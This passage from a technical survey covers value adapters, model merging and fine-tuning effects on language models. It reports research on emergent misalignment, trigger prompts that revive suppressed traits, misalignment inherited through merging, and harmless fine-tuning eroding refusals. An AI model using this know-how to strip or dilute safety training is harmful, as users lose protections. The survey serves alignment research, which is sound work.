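Another approach induces the unwanted trait during training so that the model doesn't need to learn it. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to misbehave to the training examples and leaves it out after training. This cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in one of Anthropic's production training setups. The method works poorly if the model refuses the instruction or can't carry it out. Dubiński and colleagues also found that prompts resembling the instruction could bring the trait back.

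Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with an adapter. They first train an adapter $B_uA_u$ on examples of the unwanted trait alone. Then they attach it, freeze it, and train a new adapter $BA$ on the real data, which contain both the wanted and the unwanted trait. During this stage, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \gamma_u B_u A_u + \gamma BA$$

Because $B_uA_u$ already produces the unwanted trait, $BA$ can reduce the remaining error mostly by learning the wanted trait. The developer then discards $B_uA_u$ and keeps $W + \gamma BA$. Preventative steering, from the *Persona vectors* paper, works the same way with a fixed vector in place of $B_uA_u$.

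In one test, the training data taught a model to answer in French but also contained dangerous advice about extreme sports. The team made the inoculation adapter from unrelated conversations rewritten to be malicious. After training, the model answered in French and was less misaligned than a model trained with inoculation prompting. In another test, all the French in the training data was in a cipher that the model could not write when asked. With the adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, which it did learn with inoculation prompting.

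Across nine such tests, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits most strongly on average, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Some loss is expected because the new adapter is trained alongside the inoculation adapter, which is then removed. Two variants with trainable gates, which weaken the inoculation adapter where it isn't needed, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. The average advantage over prompting is uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide and the team had designed three of the nine tests around traits that prompts cannot elicit. The effect depended on using the right adapter, since a random one of the same size did nothing and one trained on an unrelated trait worked much less well.

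The researchers also looked for prompts that trigger the unwanted trait. After inoculation prompting, even a system prompt saying "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could do so. They found no new triggers in three tests of the plain inoculation adapter, but one gated variant had a few weak ones and the other had several clearer ones. An automated search for harmful prompts covered only the plain adapter and the more cautious gated variant. It found no triggers for either, which the researchers consider weak evidence that none exist.

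To keep deference out of the tradition module, a developer could train an adapter for deference, attach it while training on traditional advice, and then remove it. Nobody has tried this with Schwartz values, and it would be harder than separating French from bad advice, because deference to elders is part of what many people mean by tradition. The developer would also have to know in advance which traits to keep out, which is difficult because training can have unexpected effects. Emergent misalignment, for example, was discovered when a model trained on code started praising Nazis, which nobody had thought to guard against.

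## Combining several value modules in one model

Few communities want only one value. The network of churches might load its tradition module together with one for benevolence, because advice about an ageing parent should respect custom and also look after the parent. The usual way to combine modules is to add their task vectors to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \alpha_i \tau_i$$

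where $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of module $i$. Adapters follow the same rule. This kind of merging needs no further training, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why the modules have to come from the same base model. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with the weights that connect to them, leaves a network's output unchanged. Two networks trained separately can therefore do the same computation in different places, and adding their weights would mix neurons with unrelated functions. Models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same arrangement, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a given neuron does roughly the same thing in each. Merging such models usually produces a network that works, but it is less certain to have the mixture of values the operator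 asked for.

### When task vectors add cleanly

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what clean addition requires. Suppose each task $t$ has its own set of inputs $D_t$, such as photographs of cars or of road signs, and no input belongs to two tasks. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Task vectors add cleanly if

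$$f\Bigl(x;\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Bigr) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t \\ f(x;\,\theta_{\text{base}}) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

On a photograph of a car, the merged model gives the same output as a model with only the car vector. On a photograph that belongs to none of the tasks, it gives the same output as the base model. Each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs, a property called weight disentanglement.

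The team tested this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on eight image-classification tasks. Adding all eight task vectors to the smallest CLIP model raised its average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, about 77% of what the separately fine-tuned models reached on their own tasks. For the largest model, the share was about 89%. So the task vectors still interfered with each other somewhat, even though the tasks had separate inputs.

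Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also measured how often adding a second task's vector changed the model's answers on the first task's inputs, and vice versa. These changes were rare at low strengths and became common once both strengths exceeded 1. Randomly initialized networks did not show this separation between tasks, so pretraining appears to create it. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) finds that one property of a model can produce both vectors that can be added without interference and weight vectors at right angles to each other. Pushing the weight vectors toward right angles during fine-tuning improved several merging methods.

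Another way to improve the addition of task vectors is to fine-tune a linear approximation of the network. Its output changes in proportion to the change in weights, so the effects of two task vectors add up exactly. Fine-tuning this way raised the share of accuracy retained to 85% in the smallest model and 93.5% in the largest. But exact addition isn't enough for disentanglement, because one vector can still change the output on the other task's inputs.

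The assumption that each task has its own inputs does not hold for value modules. A tradition module and an independence module should both affect the answer to the question about the job far from the parent. If that question belonged to both sets of inputs, the condition would require the merged model to give both modules' answers at once. The measure of interference has the same problem, because it would count as interference every change the independence module made to the tradition module's answers, even when the operator loaded both modules to get a compromise.

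Clean addition therefore needs a weaker definition for values. The operator could require each value's score to rise by the amount its setting predicts, regardless of the other settings.

### How overlap changes the strength of each value

Modules often fail even this weaker test because their vectors overlap. Suppose each module's vector has length 1, any two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the score for a value is the projection of the summed vector onto that value's direction. Each module then adds its full setting to its own value's score and 0.3 of its setting to every other value's score.

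| Settings | Resulting scores |
|---|---|
| Two modules at +1 | 1.3 on each |
| One at +1, one at −1 | 0.7 and −0.7 |
| Five modules at +1 | 2.2 on each |
| Four modules at +1, a fifth at 0 | 1.9 on the four, 1.2 on the fifth |

With five modules, the scores are more than twice what the operator asked for. In the last row, the value with no module loaded is stronger than it would be with only its own module loaded at full strength.

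If models worked like this, the operator could correct for the overlap, for example by setting each of the five modules to 1/2.2, or about 0.45. But the right setting for the tradition module would depend on which other modules were loaded, so its file couldn't specify one correct setting. This example is linear, and a real model has non-linear steps that can reduce or increase the interference.

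Making the vectors perpendicular would remove the overlap, but it could also remove a real opposition between values, such as the one between power and universalism.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about adding two activation directions for character traits, the first at full strength and the second at strength $\lambda$. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the two directions. If $c$ is zero or positive, the model can express both traits nearly fully once $\lambda$ is at least about $1 - c$. With $c = 0.3$, a strength of about 0.7 is enough, because the first direction already supplies the remaining 0.3. If $c$ is negative, the model falls short on at least one trait for every $\lambda$.

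The theorem seems to rule out combining opposed values partly because it fixes the first direction's strength at 1. In the linear illustration, two directions with a similarity of −0.3 both reach a score of 1 if the operator sets each strength to 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Only exact opposites can't be combined. Higher strengths also reduce coherence somewhat. The proof also holds only if scores respond almost linearly to small pushes and each direction works nearly perfectly alone. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues test how stably their method measures a trait, but don't test the theorem by combining traits.

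Some evidence suggests that better methods can reduce interference between directions. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) steered a model toward high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism together. Its method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, gave nearly independent control of the traits on a personality questionnaire, while simply adding the directions did not. However, that three-trait demonstration used strengths tuned for each trait to match the target, so it doesn't show that an operator could predict the result.

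### TIES and DaRE

TIES-Merging, a common method, tries to reduce interference by changing the task vectors before combining them. It first sets the smallest weight changes in each vector to zero. Then, for each weight, it picks the sign (increase or decrease) with the larger total and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose three modules change the same weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6. Plain addition gives +0.2. TIES drops the −0.6 because the increases total 0.8, which is larger than 0.6, and averages the other two to get +0.4.

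TIES's way of resolving disagreements between modules is sensible when those disagreements are mostly noise. When they reflect a real conflict between values, TIES favors whichever side made the larger changes at each weight. The operator doesn't control this choice, and a module with small weight changes could lose most of its effect.

DaRE, short for "drop and rescale", deletes a random share $p$ of the changes in each vector and divides the rest by $1-p$:

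$$\hat\tau = \frac{(1-m)\odot\tau}{1-p}$$

Here $m$ is a random list of zeros and ones in which a fraction $p$ of the entries are ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With $p = 0.5$, half of the changes become zero and the rest double.

With $p = 0.5$, DaRE cuts the number of collisions between two modules to a quarter, which is usually given as the reason it helps. But each remaining collision is four times as large, measured by the product of the two changes, so the average overlap stays the same, as would the average scores in the linear illustration. Any benefit from DaRE must therefore depend on the network's non-linear steps or on how the method interacts with the strengths an engineer chooses.

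### Five personality traits at once

*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) is the most direct test of merging for traits that resemble values. It used the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once for the high end and once for the low end of each trait, using 10,000 dialogues each time, which produced ten task vectors.

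They measured personality in two ways. The model answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory as if in an interview, and a GPT model scored its answers from 1 to 5. The model also wrote 300 words about itself, and a text-analysis program counted the language features linked to each trait.

A single vector worked well, with a correlation above 0.9 between its strength, set from 0.1 to 2.0, and the questionnaire score. Agreeableness scores could range from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that adjusts individual neurons. Strengths above 1 exaggerated the trait beyond what fine-tuning had produced, and at 2.0 the low-agreeableness model's output included the line "you're just a pawn in my game".

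For the combined test, the team merged five vectors at a time, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The model became worse at following instructions when the vectors' strengths added up to more than 2.0, so the team used at most 0.4 per trait. The table shows the correlation between settings and scores, averaged over the five traits.

| Method | Questionnaire | Language features |
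|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing the traits | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Adjusting individual neurons | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Plain addition | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Addition with DaRE | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| TIES with DaRE | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The drop in correlation from above 0.9 to 0.58, which Sun and colleagues attribute to overlap between the vectors, may overstate the interference. Single vectors had strengths up to 2.0, and merged ones only up to 0.4. A narrower range of strengths lowers a correlation even when a module works just as well, because random variation in the answers then accounts for more of the differences. The narrow range may also explain part of prompting's lead on the questionnaire, since the prompts could ask for a trait at full intensity.

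The differences between merging methods are more informative because the methods used the same range. DaRE helped on both measures, while TIES alone made no difference on the questionnaire. With DaRE, the correlation for neuroticism rose from 0.42 to 0.56, but the one for openness did not change. On language features, merging with DaRE did about as well as prompting, though neither gave close control.

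The ten vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3, even though they include both ends of each trait. Vectors for opposite ends of a trait should point in different directions unless they also share something, and these share the effect of training on personal dialogue, much as Wu and colleagues' belief adapters all learned the speaking style of a person in a counseling session. When an operator adds five such vectors, the traits may partly cancel, but the shared part accumulates. This could explain why the limit on instruction-following depended on total strength. One vector at 2.0 and five at 0.4 contain about the same amount of the shared part, and the model could still follow instructions in both cases.

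### Subtracting a trait

The shared part also explains an error in the paper. Sun and colleagues subtracted each vector from the base model to see whether this would produce the opposite trait. They write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the corresponding score, but their results show that it lowered the score for every trait.

| Trait | Base model | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
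|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting "low extraversion" therefore did not make the model more extraverted. The linear illustration predicts this, because if the high and low vectors have a similarity of 0.3, subtracting the low one also removes 0.3 of the high one. The vectors contain some information about direction, since subtracting a low-trait vector always left a higher score than subtracting the matching high-trait vector. But after subtraction the models also gave replies such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which suggests that subtraction removed much of their ability to talk as a person.

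An operator who wants to weaken a value therefore can't assume that giving its module a negative strength will work. Training a separate module on examples of the opposite behavior is safer, although that module will also overlap with the others.

### Prompts also lose control

A prompt can describe several traits without changing any weights, so it avoids collisions between task vectors, but the traits can still interfere with each other. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 14 billion weights to write texts at five levels of a quality such as humor. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, and the team calculated the rank correlation between the requested and actual order. They then repeated the test with a second quality in the prompt, held at a fixed level while the first varied.

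When the prompt for a story set a level of persuasiveness as well as humor, the correlation for humor fell from 0.81 to 0.36 in the Llama model, from 0.95 to 0.81 in Gemma, and only from 0.92 to 0.90 in Qwen. Adding a level of politeness to a request for clarity caused larger drops in Gemma and Qwen, where the correlation for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35 and from 0.89 to 0.74, respectively.

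Labroo and colleagues chose pairs that people can easily tell apart, so similarity in meaning probably doesn't explain the loss of control. Many pairs of values are more closely related than humor and persuasiveness. However, the loss varied so much among three models of similar size that it may be a weakness of particular models rather than of prompting in general.

*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) reports more favorable results. It prompted vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to show two Big Five traits together. When the prompt paired high extraversion with another trait, the models often scored 4.5 out of 5 on extraversion, compared with 5.0 when it was prompted alone and 3.9 without a prompt. When the prompt asked for low openness, openness scores stayed near 1. The traits still moved in the requested direction when combined, but sometimes less far than when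 prompted alone.

These results are compatible because moving two traits up or down is easier than holding one steady while adjusting the other through five levels. For the two communities, a prompt might be enough to make advice favor tradition or independence. A service that offers each user a set of sliders needs the finer control, which neither prompts nor merged vectors reliably provide.

### Merging models trained on different preferences

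Instead of training on examples of a trait, developers can train each module to score well with a reward model, a program that rates answers by some preference. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then averaged the weights:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i\lambda_i = 1$$

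If we write each $\theta_i$ as $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_i$, this becomes $\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i\lambda_i\tau_i$, which is the merging rule from the start of this section with strengths that can't be negative and must add up to 1. The operator can change the strengths at any time without retraining.

The method relies on the assumption that the averaged model's score on every reward is at least the average of the separate models' scores. If two models score 8 and 4 on some reward, an equal mixture should score at least 6. The researchers also hoped that the mixtures would lie on the Pareto front, the set of models that can't be improved on one reward without getting worse on another.

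They tested this on a LLaMA-7B model they had instruction-tuned, with one adapter for each reward. In news summarization, one reward favored completeness and the other factual accuracy. As the weight shifted between the two adapters, the mixtures did better than the assumption required and came close to models trained directly on weighted combinations of the rewards. Direct training takes more computation because each balance needs a new training run. On a measure of the remaining shortfall, where lower is better, the mixtures scored 0.367 against 0.340 for direct training on one dataset, and 1.176 against 1.186 on another.

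These are good results, but completeness and accuracy are not strongly opposed, and in the tests on question answering and assistant replies, the different reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate. Values that recommend opposite actions would be harder to combine. Averaging also weakens each value. In the linear illustration, an equal mixture of two modules with a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.65 on each. In *Personalized Soups* (2023), Jang and colleagues used merging after training to personalize language models.

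### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

A developer who wants several qualities in one model could also mix all the training data and fine-tune once. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging with three ways of mixing data to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. For the merged models, they used direct preference optimization to train separate versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data for different aims, then merged those versions.

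The paper's own merging method, RESM, did best. It keeps the main pieces of each task vector's singular value decomposition and makes the pieces from different modules perpendicular before adding them. It also weights the modules to reduce the effect of noise. Higher scores are better throughout the table. Salad-Bench tests safety, and OR-Bench tests whether a model avoids refusing harmless requests.

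| Version of Llama-3 | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Harmlessness data only | 58.8 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 | 0.5% |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Plain addition | 58.8 | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 | 2.8% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

Merging's advantage in average gain, 15.0% against 10.2%, comes almost entirely from OR-Bench. If Salad-Bench alone represented harmlessness, the average gains would be 2.9% for RESM and 2.5% for the best data mixture. Answering more harmless requests is an improvement, but the merged model also became slightly less safe than the original. The harmlessness module had raised the Salad-Bench score when used alone, so an operator could not have predicted the merged model's score from that module's label.

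Only four of the 13 merging methods beat the best data mixture on Llama-3, and only four did on a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. On Mistral, RESM gained 3.4%, compared with 1.5% for the best mixture. Only RESM and the singular-value method it builds on beat the best mixture on both models. Merging was also more likely to produce the top score by chance, because 13 merging methods were tested and only three mixtures. Mixing was clearly better on both models than plain addition, the merging method an operator is most likely to try first.

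Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, kept separate modules for the same three aims. Their system, TrinityX, uses a router to set each module's weight as the model processes the text, rather than combining the modules in a fixed sum. With LLaMA-2-7B as the base, the combined system won 96.8% of comparisons for helpfulness and scored 98.7% for truthful and informative answers, both higher than any version trained for a single aim.

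On safety, however, the combined system did worse than the version trained only for harmlessness. A moderation model flagged 30.0% of the combined system's answers as unsafe, compared with 23.1% for the harmlessness version and 41.0% for the base model. The version trained only for honesty had 2.1%, but this may be a fluke, because honesty-only versions of three other base models had 31% to 34%. An earlier configuration of the combined system, without the fine-tuning stage, had 22.9%. Adding that stage increased the share of unsafe answers but raised the overall score, which averages safety with helpfulness and honesty, from 48.8 to 55.1.

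The modules themselves also performed worse than the study's text suggests. Kashyap and colleagues write that task vectors improved truthfulness from 78.4% to 93.9%, but their results list 78.4% with task vectors and 93.9% without them. The vectors did lower the share of unsafe answers from 30.2% to 22.9%.

### Whether a merged model stays safe

A merged model can inherit bad behavior from one of the models combined in it. Hammoud and colleagues reported in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. Yang and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, list the spread of toxic behavior through merging as an unsolved problem.

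The risk that averaging models will weaken safety training depends partly on the base model. Suppose a developer averages three models fine-tuned from the same pretrained-only model, and only one of them had safety training. The average contains a third of that model's safety update. If all three instead start from a safety-trained model, the base already contains the whole update, so averaging does not dilute it, although each module may still weaken it.

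Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested dilution directly by blending instruction-tuned models with their pretrained-only versions. They wanted to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. Blending did so, and in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models it also raised accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than four percentage points over the instruction-tuned version. The best blends for such tests gave the instruction-tuned model a weight of about 0.4 to 0.5.

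Toxicity increased as the blend moved toward the pretrained-only model. No blend was less safe than that model, but this is a weak guarantee for a service with ordinary users. An engineer who chose the blend by accuracy and confidence would discard about half of the alignment update and would not see the loss in either measure. Hu and colleagues warn that any blend needs its own safety tests.

A provider offering 20 optional modules would have more than a million possible combinations, even if each module could only be on or off. It couldn't test them all for safety, so it would need either a reliable way to predict a combination's safety from its parts, which none of these experiments provides, or modules that cannot affect each other.

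### Skill modules that stay out of each other's way

Modules of the second kind exist for some skills. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent, Claude Code, write new abilities into small instruction-tuned models. The agent did not train the models. It designed extra attention heads and neurons and added them to existing layers, almost always leaving the original weights unchanged. Each addition has a gate, a function that is exactly zero unless the text matches the format of the module's task. In simplified form, a layer with several modules computes

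$$h' = F(h) + \sum_i g_i(h)\,m_i(h)$$

where $F$ is the original layer, $m_i$ is what module $i$ adds, and $g_i$ is its gate. If the gates never open on the same text, this satisfies Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' condition by construction.

The modules handled tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them, working out who is lying, and multiplying long numbers. Combining five modules raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 19.95 to 41.05. A model from the same family with 7 billion weights scored 35.01. Combining four modules raised Gemma-3-1B-it's score from 10.25 to 32.86. The gains came only from the six subtasks that had modules.

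Each combined model made exactly the same next-token predictions as its original on about a million tokens of unrelated text when both ran at the same numerical precision. The combined models also gave the same answers as their originals to 15,845 questions from other tests. Ordinary adapters trained for comparison changed the predictions on unrelated text.

Rivadeneira Quintero predicted the side effects of each combination before assembling it, and the predictions were correct. Operators would want this predictability from value modules. The predictions were easy in one respect, because the chosen modules had almost no side effects on unrelated text when tested separately. Four of the 45 modules had small side effects, and the combined models included none of those four.

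Each new module also had to pass a test before it was added to the combination. It could not change any predictions on the practice questions for any module in the combination, including its own. The rule followed an early failure in which a gate opened at every line break and disrupted the tracking module. In Gemma, every multiplication module failed the test because it either lost its own correct answers when combined with the tracking module or changed the tracking module's answers. So modules with gates can still interfere with each other, but the test detected the interference before anyone used the combination.

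### Why values are harder to combine than skills

The skill modules work together because each has its own inputs and a correct answer to check against. A request to multiply two numbers doesn't involve the tracking module, and if adding a second module changes the answer, something has gone wrong. But because their triggers are narrow, some modules lose accuracy when a question is reworded. Gemma's combined model solved only 78.3% of reworded questions on one navigation task.

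Value modules can't rely on a fixed format, because a question about family duty can be worded in any way. Suppose an engineer built reliable gates that activated a tradition module for questions about family and an independence module for questions about careers. The modules wouldn't interfere with each other on most requests. But the question about taking a job far from an ageing parent concerns both family and careers, so it would activate both modules.

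Such conflicts are common in requests for personal advice, and they have no correct answer that an entry test could protect. If loading the independence module changes the advice, the change could be interference or what the operator wanted. The only way to tell is to decide how much duty should count against independence in that situation.

The strengths $\alpha_i$ set how far the weights move, not which value takes priority in a conflict. The same settings might favor duty on one question and independence on another. An operator who wants a particular priority has to specify it separately, for example by training a module on examples where the two values conflict. That module would represent a judgment about one pair of values, and ten values form 45 pairs.

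## How small fine-tunes weaken safety behavior

A value module also has to keep working after later training. An operator who has chosen a set of modules may still want to train the model for other work, such as bookkeeping or customer service. Researchers have studied the effects of such training most closely for safety behavior.

### What harmless training does to refusals

In the best-known early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of their answers to 330 prohibited requests. Training on deliberately harmful examples removed most of the safety behavior. Training on ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened it, but less.

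Results on newer models vary widely. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested 150 saved versions of two small models on 440 unsafe requests. Training on harmless data made the models comply more often in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, the same data and settings gave a compliance rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Researchers who train only one model per method could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the method.

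In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data often didn't leave models less safe. They trained adapters for four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, then tested the fine-tuned models on 1,840 harmful requests. Safety usually fell early in training and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average than before training. The two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start, and Qwen3-4B, which gave 27% harmful answers before training, became safer.

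Some of the apparent losses were measurement errors. Models trained to answer science questions with a single letter also answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge model labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Results also depended on the test. After math training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

This may explain why results differ between two studies of the same model. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) also trained an adapter for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school math, and harmful answers rose from 11% to 28%. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the most accurate math adapter raised them only from 5% to 7%. Both teams used the same judge model but different harmful requests and training settings.

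How much refusals weaken also depends on how much of the model is trained. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training all the weights of two instruction-tuned models, a Llama and a Qwen, on a little harmless data greatly weakened their refusals, while adapters trained on the same data left refusals about as strong as before. With more data, the Llama adapters also weakened refusals considerably, but the Qwen adapters hardly did. These results are fairly good news for value modules, which are usually adapters.

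### Why refusals are fragile

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is likely to follow, even from a model with little safety training. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that this is largely what happened in the Llama 2 and Gemma models it studied. Harmless fine-tuning teaches a model to start answering straight away, and once the opening words change, the model has learned little that would make it refuse later in the answer. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method that restricts how much the probabilities of the first few tokens can change.

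Safety training can be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and measured how strongly the model then avoided each token of an unsafe answer. Averaged over three models, the effect between the 20th and 100th tokens was 2.7 times as large as with standard preference training.

As with jailbreaks, a model can represent harm without refusing, even well into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then examined the activations at that point. The further an answer had gone, the easier it was to tell from these activations whether it was harmful.

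Guo and colleagues found something similar after fine-tuning on harmless data. They translated each layer's activations into word probabilities. The signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words had become stronger. They concluded that fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognizing harm to refusing.

Their evidence that this happens in the last layer is weaker than it looks. Copying that layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones. But the model only rescales the activations and converts them into word probabilities after the last layer, so copying them almost necessarily copies the next word. A better clue is that, by the team's measure, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes in the last layer's MLP, compared with 1.2 times for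 answers to science questions.

Another explanation is forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having a model answer the training questions itself and then training it on those answers. The procedure was the same, but the model had little new to learn, and safety fell much less. The damage therefore comes mainly from the new content or format rather than the fine-tuning procedure itself. This also fits the few-tokens account, because the model's own answers already begin the way it normally would.

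Careless training can make the loss worse. By choosing settings that made training more stable, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the model less useful. They also kept a running average of the weights:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after training step $t$, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average moves. The average changes less abruptly than the weights, and using it as the final model lowered the share of unsafe answers to about 3%. One of the three instruction datasets caused almost no loss of safety even without these measures. These figures come from a crude test that counts an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase.

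The prompt template, the fixed text placed around each user's message, is another training choice. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) lists control of the template, during both training and use, among the known defenses. This may work because a model ties what it learns to the context in which it learned it, which is also why misalignment can be limited to prompts that contain a trigger. Using a different template after fine-tuning than during it could therefore preserve more of the model's earlier behavior.

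### Cultural values change too

Fine-tuning can shift a model's measured cultural values as well as its refusals. In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of different sizes on mathematics, medicine or law, and these values changed even though the data seemed neutral.

The test has 60 questions and covers four contrasts: traditional and secular-rational values, survival and self-expression, collectivism and individualism, and traditional and progressive gender roles. A model answers each question 20 times. GPT-4o then compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and picks the one that is, for example, more individualistic. The score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picks the model's answer.

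For mathematics, the paper also gives figures for two Qwen3 models. The drift score is 0 for an unchanged model.

| Model | Math accuracy before | Math accuracy after | Value drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36.5% | 38.1% | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 57.7% | 0.077 |

The smaller model learned less math but drifted more. Part of the drift could be noise, because the comparison sets the original model's drift to 0 instead of testing that model twice to see how much its score varies. Math training may also have made the answers shorter or drier, which a judge could mistake for a change in values. Even so, the result is a warning for the network of churches, because the first contrast includes religion, ties between parents and children, and respect for authority. Later training in bookkeeping might shift the same values the tradition module was meant to set.

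*Value Drifts* (2025) found that ordinary instruction data also shapes a model's values in the first place. As models learned to follow instructions, their stances on value-laden topics changed quickly and early, and two general-purpose datasets gave the same model different values. Later preference training changed little. Nobody designed these datasets to teach values, so a developer who picks one for its usefulness probably doesn't check which values it teaches.

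### Repairing the model by projection

The person who has to repair a model often did not train it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and many of these derivatives have incomplete documentation. Repairs that need only the finished weights are therefore attractive.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) is one such repair. It takes the alignment update of each weight matrix, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$, and projects the adapter's update $\Delta W$ onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$:

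$$\Delta W' = \hat C\,\Delta W, \qquad \hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The method applies the projection only in layers where the update and its projection differ enough in direction. The resulting update is meant to solve the new task while staying within a space related to safety.

The exact formula has no effect when $V$ is square and has full rank, as the difference between two fully trained matrices normally does, because $\hat C$ is then the identity matrix. Djuhera and colleagues instead use $C = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$. This multiplies the part of the update along each singular direction $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, which favors the directions that alignment training changed most. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful updates have strong effects along these directions, so it's unclear why favoring them should restore safety. The method may work partly by shrinking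 the whole update.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the repair. The table compares the most accurate ordinary adapter with the most accurate Safe LoRA version. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Harmful answers before training | Ordinary adapter: accuracy | Ordinary adapter: harmful answers | Safe LoRA: accuracy | Safe LoRA: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
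| Llama-3.2-1B, math | 9.4 | 35.8 | 11.2 | 32.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 5.1 | 68.5 | 6.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, math | 27.0 | 72.8 | 8.5 | 79.1 | 6.9 |
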